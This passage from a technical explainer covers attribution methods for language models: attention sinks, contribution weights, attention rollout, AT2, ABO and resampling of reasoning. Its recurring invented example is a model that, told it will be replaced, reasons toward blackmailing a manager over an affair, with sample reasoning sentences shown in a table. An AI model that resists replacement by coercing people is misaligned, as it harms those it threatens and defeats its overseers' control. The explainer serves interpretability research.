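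GPT-2 is small and old, and other models form their sinks differently. Many form strong sinks without a constant term in their queries. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a single unit in a feed-forward block then adds very large numbers to the marked token's vector. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) also finds that the length of the first token's vector in Llama 2 jumps at the layer where the sink appears. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink to a two-block circuit that needs no meaningful content. The circuit relies only on the rule that each position attends to itself and earlier positions, so the first position can attend only to itself.

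Yona and colleagues found that when a prompt repeats one word many times, the first attention layer averages many nearly identical values and gets almost the same result as for a single word standing alone. It then marks each repeated word as if it came first, so the repeated words look as bright on a heatmap as a normal sink. Somebody looking for the source of a strange output could easily think this brightness means that the repeated word's meaning mattered.

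### Whether sinks are inert

In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) gradually shrank the value vector of the first token, an attention sink, in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's predictions became steadily worse, although shrinking the vector should make little difference if it were already close to zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute the decline to the vector's direction. The value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point slightly the same way, with an average cosine of about 0.2, while the first token's points slightly against them, at about −0.2. Many small weights on irrelevant tokens would otherwise add up to a push in the shared direction, and the sink's vector cancels part of it.

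Other studies find both inert and active sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that read both images and text. In the model families with full attention, the sinks inside an image took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within that image but contributed only 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the vector's direction, with a cosine of at least 0.98 between the vectors before and after removal. In the Gemma-4 layers whose sliding window cannot reach the text sink, the image sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction a lot, with cosines of 0.02 to 0.67.

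Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds of sink within single image models and tested them with the two removals from the three-token example. When a sink had a very short value vector, zeroing the value changed little in the model's final layer, but removing the attention to the sink was much more disruptive. Sinks with values of normal length added much the same vector at every position, and either removal mattered. Replacing a sink's value with the sink value from a different image did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary value, so even the active sinks mostly supplied something that did not depend on the picture. These were image models, so the proportions may differ in language models.

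Removal experiments alone can't easily show whether the sinks' content matters. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that zeroing the largest entries in the sinks' keys made models for audio, video and text perform worse on two benchmarks. This shows that the models need the attention pattern, but not that they need the sinks' content, because changing the keys also shifts attention weight from the sinks to other tokens.

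Much of the dispute arises because "inert" can mean either that a token's content has little effect or that its presence does. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the beginning-of-sequence marker always in first place, then deleted it. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity of about 15 to about 1,900). In models trained without a fixed marker, leaving it out made almost no difference, because whatever token came first became the attention sink. A deletion test on the first kind of model would rank the marker as a leading cause of every output, harmful or not. That ranking would correctly reflect the marker's total effect, but it wouldn't help explain why a particular prompt led to blackmail.

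Many people leave the first token out of the heatmap and rescale the remaining weights. In the three-token example, this gives "replace" 0.75 and "affair" 0.25, which is still the wrong order, and it makes a nearly inactive head look active. Sinks can also form later in a text. *Attention Sinks* (2025) argues that some of these later sinks write a shared tag into all the tokens that attend to them, and that deeper layers can use this tag to group those tokens. We can't tell from brightness alone whether a token in the middle of a prompt is a sink that tags other tokens, an inactive sink, or not a sink at all.

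### Direction, and heads that cancel

Norms correct for the length of a vector but not for its direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore multiply three factors:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos\left(o_i, f(x_j)\right)$$

The first factor is the attention weight, and the second is the length of the transformed value relative to the output. The third is 1 if the transformed value points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. The tokens' contribution weights add up to 1, but individual weights can be negative. For example, if one token adds 3 in some direction and another subtracts 2, the output is 1 and their contribution weights are 3 and −2.

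In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 45 percent of the variation in contribution weights among tokens after the first. Adding length raised this to 58 percent, and adding direction instead of length raised it to 83 percent. For the first token, the attention weight explained only 8 percent.

These percentages describe how the parts of a formula relate to the whole, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested whether the formula identifies tokens that affect the model's predictions. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they ranked tokens by each measure, zeroed the values of the highest-ranked ones in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Predictions worsened most at every removal rate when tokens were ranked by contribution weight, and least when they were ranked by raw attention weight. The comparison somewhat favours contribution weights,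 since zeroing values is the kind of removal that their formula describes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also left sinks out of the main test, and they measured prediction in general rather than any particular behaviour.

For a harmful output, we can adapt the idea by measuring each vector along the direction that raises the logit of the harmful word. Comparing two words is better still, because a token can raise both logits equally. If "affair" adds 4.0 to the logits of both "expose" and "thank", it makes neither more likely relative to the other. Attention weights don't show whether a token raises one word's logit more than another's, because the head uses the same weights for every word in the vocabulary.

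Heads can also cancel each other. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of "expose" when it attends to "affair", and another head in the same layer subtracts 2. Averaging their attention weights gives "affair" a large weight, although the two heads together have no effect on the logit. To account for cancellation within a layer, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure each head's contribution against the combined output of all the heads. This also reduces the influence attributed to inactive heads, which an average of attention weights counts as much as active ones. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that a head can look active in its attention pattern while all its values are near zero, and it identifies such heads by the size of their output instead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use removal tests to learn how much each head should count.

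### Positions stop standing for their own tokens

The analysis so far covers a single layer. Earlier layers have already mixed information from other positions into the vector at the position of "affair", so that vector is not only about the word "affair". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) gives this mixing as the reason raw attention weights are unreliable explanations. To address this, it proposes attention rollout, which follows the weights back through the layers to the original tokens.

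Rollout first allows for the fact that each position keeps its own vector when a layer adds to it. It does so by replacing a layer's matrix of attention weights, $A$, with an average of that matrix and the identity matrix, $I$, which stands for every position keeping what it has:

$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

It then multiplies these matrices across the layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that this is the same as multiplying the weights along every path from an input token to the output and adding up the products.

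For example, suppose a two-layer model processes a text that contains a manager's name and then a full stop. In the first layer, the full stop gives a weight of 0.6 to the name and 0.4 to itself, and the last position attends only to itself. In the second layer, the last position gives 0.5 to the full stop and 0.5 to itself. A heatmap of the second layer shows no weight on the name. Rollout halves the weights between different positions, so the name gets $0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.075$, the full stop gets 0.175 and the last position gets 0.75. This improves on the heatmap because the name now appears in the result.

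Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed better than raw weights with two other measures of importance. One is based on removing tokens, and the other on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) notes that rollout still assumes token identities combine linearly according to the attention weights. Rollout therefore has every problem that comes from treating weights as amounts. It ignores the values, and it can't represent cancellation because none of its numbers are negative. It also assumes an equal split between old and new content instead of measuring the split in the model.

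Sinks make this worse because rollout multiplies their weights across layers. Suppose every later position gives the first one a weight of 0.563, the average that Ran-Milo and colleagues measured in GPT-2. Each layer then moves about 28 percent of the remaining share to the first token. After eight layers, the first token has about 93 percent of the total, leaving 7 percent for all the others. Later methods trace back better quantities than the raw weights. According to *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), these include the norms of transformed values and the effects of the residual connection and normalisation.

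### Where a sum of contributions stops working

Better formulas can correct a heatmap for the length and direction of value vectors, for cancellation within a layer and, roughly, for mixing across layers. But they treat the attention weights in a given run as fixed, and sometimes a token's most important effect is to change those weights.

Suppose an early sentence in the prompt says that a manager will replace the model, and a later one mentions the manager's affair. One head copies information about the replacement to the last position, which changes the query that a head in a higher layer computes there. That second head then attends to "affair" and copies its content. Its heatmap shows "affair", and a contribution formula also assigns the contribution to "affair", since the content came from there. Yet without the sentence about replacement, the second head would have attended to something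 else.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, study how such redirection works. They isolate small components of a token's vector that earlier parts of the network write and that provably cause later heads to attend where they do. Their method needs only one pass through the model for each prompt, and with it they found a surprising amount of coordination across heads. So the cause of a large weight between two positions may lie at a third position that has little weight in the heatmap.

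For very small changes, researchers can use calculus to trace influence through queries and keys, as Xu and colleagues did for their bounds. Deleting a sentence is a large change, and softmax weights shift sharply under large changes. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising the third score to 4 takes its weight from 0.09 to 0.84. To find out where the attention would have gone, a researcher has to change the sentence and run the model again. Replacing a head's weights and its values separately can then show which carried the effect.

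Feed-forward blocks create a similar problem because their output isn't proportional to their input. Suppose that a unit passes on only the part of its input above 1.5, and that attention heads bring it an input of 1 from each of two tokens. Together the tokens produce an output of 0.5, but removing either one reduces the output to zero, even though each supplied only half of the input. A real example is the Llama 2 unit that creates the sink, which turns a small marking signal from the first attention layer into an enormous vector. Yona and colleagues confirmed the unit's role by switching it off.

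The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the program then draws a token at random according to them. Attention may help explain why "expose" had a probability of 4 percent rather than 1, but even a full account of the network's arithmetic can't explain why the program drew that word in this run.

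## What tests of attention weights against removal have found

An attention head can give a position a large weight and still take almost nothing from it. We can't work out from the arithmetic alone how often this happens, so researchers have measured it by removing words, or the attention to them, and checking whether the output changes most when they remove the positions with the largest weights. The first large tests, in 2019, started a dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Since then, researchers have also tried to find which combination of weights best predicts the effect of a removal.

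### The case against attention as explanation

The 2019 tests used small text classifiers. In a typical test, a recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state, which can carry information about any other word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states. A final layer turns the sum into a label such as "positive review". Each text has only one set of weights, and many papers presented a heatmap of them as the reason for the prediction.

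Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that this was a mistake:

1. Weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. If the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction.
3. In recurrent models, neither of these generally holds.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested how well attention weights agree with gradients (the response to tiny changes in the input) and with leave-one-out, which means deleting a word, running the model again and recording how much the prediction changes. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, detecting diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about a text.

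They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in a text that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.3 means that 65 percent of pairs are ranked in the same order. The table gives average values for some of the tasks. The "averaging" model has no recurrent network, so each word's vector carries information about that word only.

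| Task | Attention and leave-one-out (recurrent) | Attention and gradients (recurrent) | Attention and gradients (averaging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Baseball or hockey posts, baseball | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Across tasks, the average rank correlation (tau) between attention and leave-one-out in the recurrent models ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. One objection is that most words in a long text hardly matter, so their ranking is nearly arbitrary and lowers tau. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should affect every measure equally, yet leave-one-out's tau with gradients was on average more than 0.2 higher than its tau with attention. They concede that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is ground truth, and that attention might still agree with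 both about the few most important words. Leave-one-out also misses words that are each enough on their own to produce the output, because removing one leaves the others in place. Low agreement may therefore sometimes reflect a flaw in leave-one-out rather than in attention.

To test the second premise, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" the largest weight and scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They also found weights that concentrated on "was" and left the score at 0.01.

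For each text, they then searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the real ones but change the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The difference was often close to 0.69, the largest possible on the scale used. The clearest exception was hospital records with a diabetes diagnosis, probably because a few words in them reveal the diagnosis. Moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

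Such different weights can give the same result because the attention layer computes a weighted average of hidden states. If the recurrent network has already encoded in every hidden state that the review is negative, the average will be negative whatever the weights are. The experiment therefore shows that the prediction didn't depend on how the model distributed its attention. The word "waste" may still have been important, since the hidden state at "was" may have been negative only because "waste" was nearby.

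### Erasing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test that did not consider how the hidden states were computed. They set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

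Serrano and Smith found that erasing the largest attention weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one. When it had less, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. But in their main model, erasing the largest weight left the label unchanged for more than 80 percent of texts in every dataset, even though the model typically spread its attention over ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that a question about sport may contain several sentences that each identify the topic. The label would then be overdetermined, as in the invented blackmail example, where either of two sentences was enough.

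They therefore erased weights in groups, starting from the top of a ranking and continuing until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by gradients was better. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Often the label changed only after they had erased a large part of the text's weights, including many so small that they would barely show on a heatmap.

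The label changed after far fewer removals when each hidden state could draw on only two neighbours on either side. With no mixing between positions, it changed after fewer still, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace's results with an averaging model fit this pattern. Both findings suggest that much of the problem comes from treating a weight on a hidden state as a weight on the word at that position.

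### Whether a second heatmap refutes the first

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected the premise that different weights should give a different prediction. They argued that a heatmap offers one explanation of a prediction, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false. They also objected that no model had produced the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, whereas an attention layer computes its weights for every text with the same learned parameters.

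They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by retraining them with every attention weight fixed at the same value and comparing F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. On news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is unsurprising that shuffling the weights had little effect there. On diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the original model with eight random seeds. For records without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between seeds, which makes the adversarial weights for those records less remarkable.

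Next they trained complete adversarial models to match the original model's predictions on a whole dataset while attending differently. This worked, but the results were less dramatic than those of the text-by-text search. On film reviews, for example, the adversarial model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, and its attention by 0.405 out of a possible 0.69.

Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned for itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial model's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, although the adversarial weights worked just as well as the original ones on the anemia records.

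This last result doesn't establish causal responsibility, because a word can be a good clue to the right label without being what the original model relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model actually reached its output. Finding out which sentence led to a blackmail email requires a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, and say their own adversarial models should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation.

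### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The 2019 figures don't apply to today's language models. Those classifiers had one attention layer and a few labels, whereas a language model has hundreds of attention heads or more and chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. With only two labels, it is easy to change the weights without changing the prediction. Serrano and Smith warn that their measure would be too coarse for language modelling, where almost any removal might change the top choice. They also didn't test multi-head attention or any layer other than the last.

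The explanation for the poor results does apply to transformers. In the recurrent models, each hidden state already combined information from many words before the attention layer weighted it, and a transformer's earlier layers mix information in the same way. However, all the mixing within a single pass of an ordinary transformer goes through attention heads, whereas a recurrent network also moves information between words by a route that its attention weights don't record. The full set of a transformer's weights, from every head in every layer, could therefore be much more informative than the single set in a 2019 classifier, if someone finds the right way to combine them.

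### Two scores for judging an attribution

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use removal as the standard for judging whether a combination is right. They divide the prompt into sources, which can be sentences or single tokens, and give each source an attribution score for one sentence of the model's response. They remove a source by attention blocking, which hides its tokens from every head in every layer, so the other weights increase to make up for the blocked ones. They then measure the probability of the original response sentence again.

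Their simpler measure is the top-k drop. They remove the $k$ sources with the highest attribution scores, usually five, and record how far the log-probability of the sentence falls:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the sentence. With natural logarithms, a drop of 3 means the sentence became about 20 times less likely. A larger drop means the attribution method picked sources that mattered more.

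The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole ranking, while the top-k drop tests only the top. The experimenter removes many random subsets of sources, each time adding up the attribution scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the output's probabilities measured after each removal.

For example, suppose three sentences have attribution scores of 5, 2 and 1. This table shows four random removals with invented probabilities:

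| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Measured probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| First and third | 6 | 0.30 |
| First | 5 | 0.20 |
| Second and third | 3 | 0.04 |
| Second | 2 | 0.05 |

The sums put the removals in nearly the right order, with only the last two swapped, and the LDS is 0.8.

We can also use random removals to produce attribution scores. ContextCite, an earlier method by Cohen-Wang and others, removes each source with a probability of one half, repeats this at least 32 times for the same response, and fits a linear model to the results. Each source's coefficient is its score. Because a response often depends on only a few sources, the fitting procedure favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero. This allows the method to work with fewer removals than there are sources. However, every new response needs its own set of removals.

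### Learning how much each head should count

Attribution with Attention, or AT2, is Cohen-Wang and colleagues' attempt to predict these effects from attention weights without any removals for the new response. Each head $h$ gets one coefficient, $\theta_h$, and the score of a source $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar a_h(s)$$

where $\bar a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to all the tokens in $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response sentence. If every coefficient is the same, this is the plain average that many heatmaps show. For Qwen3-8B, AT2 would have 1,152 coefficients to learn.

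Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients to experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed 32 random sets of tokens and measured the probability of the response each time, which took about 64,000 passes through the model. They started with equal coefficients and adjusted them to maximize the correlation between the predicted and measured effects. To score a new response, AT2 needs only the attention weights and the learned coefficients. Scoring takes less than half as long as one pass through the model, even when AT2 has to recompute the weights.

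The tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to summarise news and answer questions from supplied documents. They also used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes a chain of thought, on reading problems and questions of opinion, where the sources included sentences from the chain of thought. AT2 beat both the plain average and a gradient method on the top-k drop and the LDS. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with a substantial number of removals for each response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did quite poorly.

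In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and stated the distances of a kicker's three field goals. The plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token in the report, while AT2 and ContextCite's procedure both picked out tokens related to the field goals. The useful heads, those with the largest coefficients, clustered in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly across layers in the other two models. Someone drawing the attention weights of a single layer would therefore have no general rule for choosing it.

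Attention weights can also be combined effectively without learned coefficients. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, took the strongest weight that any head gave each token in each layer, then multiplied these weights across layers. A token scores highly only if some head attends to it strongly in almost every layer. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 350 questions about short passages, removing tokens in order of importance and, separately, in reverse order. On their measure of how much more the important tokens mattered, attention rollout scored 0.039, their method 0.118, and a gradient-based method that needs more computation 0.126. Averaging and rollout therefore do poorly partly because they don't extract all the information in the weights.

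Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the AT2 approach to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions, blocked attention to random sets of regions, and learned one coefficient per head to predict how much less likely a step of the reasoning became. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task, show how much the learning contributes:

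| Scoring method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Gradient-based method (AttnLRP) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned combination of heads | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Random scores probably reach an LDS of 0.31 because they are all positive. Their sum therefore rises with the number of regions kept, and keeping more of the image generally makes the original reasoning more likely. Compared with that baseline, the plain average is only slightly informative. The learned combination uses the same weights and has nearly twice the LDS of the plain average. A larger non-linear network predicted the effects no better than one coefficient per head did.

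These results support the claim that, on ordinary tasks such as summarising and answering questions, attention weights can predict how much removing part of the input would lower the probability of an existing output, once researchers have used removals to learn a coefficient for how much each head counts. This is good evidence that attention contains a causal signal, but it doesn't support reading causes from an uncalibrated heatmap. The researchers learned and tested the coefficients only by blocking attention, so replacing a sentence with different text might give different effects.

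### Finding a password in irrelevant text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, ran a harder test of AT2 and other methods. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. They assumed that only the opening instructions, the hidden sentence and the final question could affect the answer, and measured each method's "hit ratio", the share of its total score that fell on those parts.

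For Mistral-7B, AT2's hit ratio was 20 percent in prompts of 1,000 tokens and under 6 percent in prompts of 10,000. The other methods were generally worse. The measure exaggerates this decline, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse in long texts. In the longest prompts, the relevant parts make up only 0.72 percent of the tokens, so a hit ratio of 5.6 percent means that the average relevant token scored about eight times as high as the average irrelevant one. In the short prompts, it scored only about three times as high. The hit ratio fell because the longer prompts contained many more irrelevant tokens, whose small scores added up. The assumption that irrelevant text has no effect is also doubtful, because blocking even an uninformative token can change how heads divide their attention.

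Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) starts from an intervention on attention scores. When three contradictory passwords were hidden in a text, the model favoured the one that came first. Adding a growing bias to the attention scores of the second password's sentence, before the softmax, raised that password's probability from about 14 to about 40 percent and switched the model's answer to it.

ABO turns this into an attribution method. It gives each token $i$ in the prompt a bias $\alpha_i$, shared by all heads and layers, and searches for the biases that minimise

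$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $y$ is the output token to explain, and $x$ is the prompt. The first term rewards biases that make $y$ more likely. In the second, $\sigma$ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large biases. The penalty leaves large biases only on tokens that help make $y$ more likely. The method uses the biases as attribution scores. ABO's hit ratios for Mistral-7B were 45 percent in the short prompts and 15 percent in the longest.

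ABO also did better than AT2 in a removal test. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring 95 percent of tokens from long question-answering prompts, Qwen3-14B answered 51 percent of questions correctly with ABO's ranking and 36 percent with AT2's. It answered none correctly with the baseline that treated all tokens alike.

But adding a bias tests what would happen if the model attended to a token more, not what the token did in the original run. In one arithmetic problem, a model overlooked the word "remaining" and gave the wrong answer. Adding a bias to that word corrected the answer. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with 50 problems that models had misread, choosing the overlooked words by hand, and the models got 45 right. The extra attention gave these words an influence they had largely lacked. A token could therefore get a high ABO score even if it had little to do with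 the actual output.

### Removing the triggers of toxic text

Zhang and colleagues also tested toxic text, a kind of harmful output, using 1,225 prompts known to elicit it from language models. They used several methods to find the tokens in each prompt that most encouraged words from a list of toxic terms. They then replaced those tokens with spaces, let Mistral-7B-Instruct continue the prompt for 20 tokens, and rated the result with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. The comparison methods included TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and TDD, which compares the model's predictions over the vocabulary.

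| Method used to choose the tokens | Toxicity | Threats | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| TDD | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| AT2 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ABO | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

This experiment comes closer to our question than the others, because the model wrote new text after each change and the classifier rated that text's toxicity. Removing the tokens found by the two attention-based methods roughly halved the toxicity. However, the experiment had no control that removed random tokens, or just the rudest words in the prompt. Removing the insults from a prompt full of them should make the continuation politer, and people can find insults without attention weights. The experiment would be more convincing with prompts whose triggers don't look harmful.

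### Whether the calibration would hold for misaligned outputs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general collection of instructions or reasoning problems as when learned from the task itself. Coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. Since coefficients learned from general instructions transferred to news summaries, they might also transfer to blackmail emails.

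Most of the test tasks reward the model for finding facts in a text and repeating them, so a head that attends to a fact and copies it is a good guide to what mattered. The emails would differ from the summaries because a sentence saying that the model will soon be replaced may contribute to blackmail without supplying any of the email's words. It may instead change what later heads attend to, and no one has shown that the same heads would reveal this. Kang and colleagues restricted their training data further, learning their coefficients only from cases where the model's final answer was correct.

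Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method, AT2. First, attention relates to the model's whole predicted distribution, not to the particular token sampled from it. Second, AT2 captures only first-order effects, adding up the sources' separate contributions and ignoring interactions between them.

In the invented blackmail example, where either threatening sentence was enough to cause blackmail, the best-fitting linear model gives sentences A and B coefficients equal to their Shapley values, 29.5 and 28.5 points. It therefore predicts that removing A from the full prompt would lower the rate of blackmail by 29.5 points, but the actual drop is 3 points.

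AT2 and the image method also explain an existing text one token at a time, with everything before each token kept fixed, so they miss any effect that a prompt sentence has on the email through the chain of thought. Calibrating attention against the rate of misbehaviour would require generating new responses after every removal. With 2,000 examples, 32 removals per example and 100 runs per removal, that would take 6.4 million complete responses, while AT2 needed only 64,000 single passes.

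## Resuming generation from an earlier token, and how to read the result

To capture effects that pass through later text, researchers go back to an earlier point, keep everything before it, and let the model write the rest again. They repeat this many times and count how often each outcome appears. Each complete continuation is called a rollout.

### From one transcript to a curve

Take a transcript in which a model reasoned for a while and then sent a blackmail email. The procedure has five steps:

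1. Cut the text at a chosen token, usually the end of a sentence.
2. Give the model the prompt and everything it had written up to the cut.
3. Generate many rollouts, perhaps 100, with the same temperature and tools as in the original run.
4. Classify each rollout by a fixed rule, such as whether it contains a blackmail message.
5. Repeat this at other cuts and plot the rate of blackmail against the position of the cut.

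The effect of a sentence is the rate just after it minus the rate just before it:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = P(Y \mid s_t, a_t) - P(Y \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix before the sentence, $a_t$ is the sentence, and $Y$ is the outcome. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) calls this the sentence's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. It compares the sentence with what the model might have written at that point, weighted by probability, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a replacement.

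In this invented example, a model wrote five sentences of reasoning before it acted. The experimenter generated 100 rollouts after each one.

| Sentence | Blackmail after it | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager will replace me tonight. | 10% | | |
| 2. I can read all of his email. | 12% | +2 | −7 to +11 |
| 3. His affair would give me leverage. | 55% | +43 | +31 to +55 |
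| 4. He would want to keep it from his wife. | 60% | +5 | −9 to +19 |
| 5. I will write to him and set out my terms. | 98% | +38 | +28 to +48 |

To find the effect of sentence 1, the experimenter would also need to resume from the end of the prompt.

### How many rollouts a curve needs

Sentences 3 and 5 clearly raised the rate. The data don't settle whether sentence 4 did, because the interval for its effect runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 19. To get an interval of plus or minus $w$ around a difference between two rates, the number of rollouts needed at each cut is about

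$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{w^2}$$

For rates near 50 percent and a margin of 5 points, an experimenter needs about 770 rollouts at each cut. With that many, an observed difference of 5 points would only just be distinguishable from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 55 to 60 percent, the experimenter would need about 1,500 rollouts at each cut.

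Small samples can produce apparent turning points. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that if the true success rate is 50 percent, four rollouts will include at least three successes 31 percent of the time. When Bulut increased the rollouts from four to eight for 148 ambiguous prefixes, about a third still had three to five successes. Those prefixes probably had intermediate success rates, rather than rates near 0 or 100 percent that four rollouts were too few to reveal.

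Testing every sentence in a long text can also produce many false positives. If none of 144 sentences had any effect, testing each at the 5 percent level would still produce about seven. Neighbouring tests share data, so if the rate at one cut is too high by chance, the curve shows a rise before that cut and a fall after it. The largest jump on a curve is likely to be an overestimate, because random error helped to make it the largest, so the experimenter should measure it again with fresh rollouts.

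Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts at each step. To deal with the false positives, they assumed that the rate stays level for a while and then jumps, which let them pool the rollouts from all the steps on a level stretch. They counted a step as consequential only if there was at least a 95 percent probability that it had changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points. In one set of mathematics problems, only 1.8 percent of the steps written by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, met this standard.

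### Swapping text and forcing an answer

An experimenter can also change the text before resuming, for example by replacing "leverage" in sentence 3 with "sympathy", and compare rollouts from the two versions. This tests one contrast, whereas resuming from an unchanged prefix compares the sentence with alternatives the model itself generates. The edited text may also be one the model would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) found that such off-policy edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

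Another method interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, for instance by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" after the cut. This measures what the model would answer now, while resuming measures where it would eventually end up. Forced answers are cheap, because the experimenter can read the probability of a short answer from a single pass through the network. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns them into a score for a whole chain of thought:

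$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\left(p_k, p_T\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer if the model has to answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, $T$ is the total number of tokens, and JS measures the difference between the two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. The paper takes a score of zero to mean that the answer depends only on the question. That is too strong, because the score is computed from a single chain of thought, and a different chain might have led to a different answer.

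Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured answer probabilities at the end of each reasoning step in several model families. The probabilities typically shifted from short-lived guesses to one stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping at the shift shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with a negligible loss of performance.

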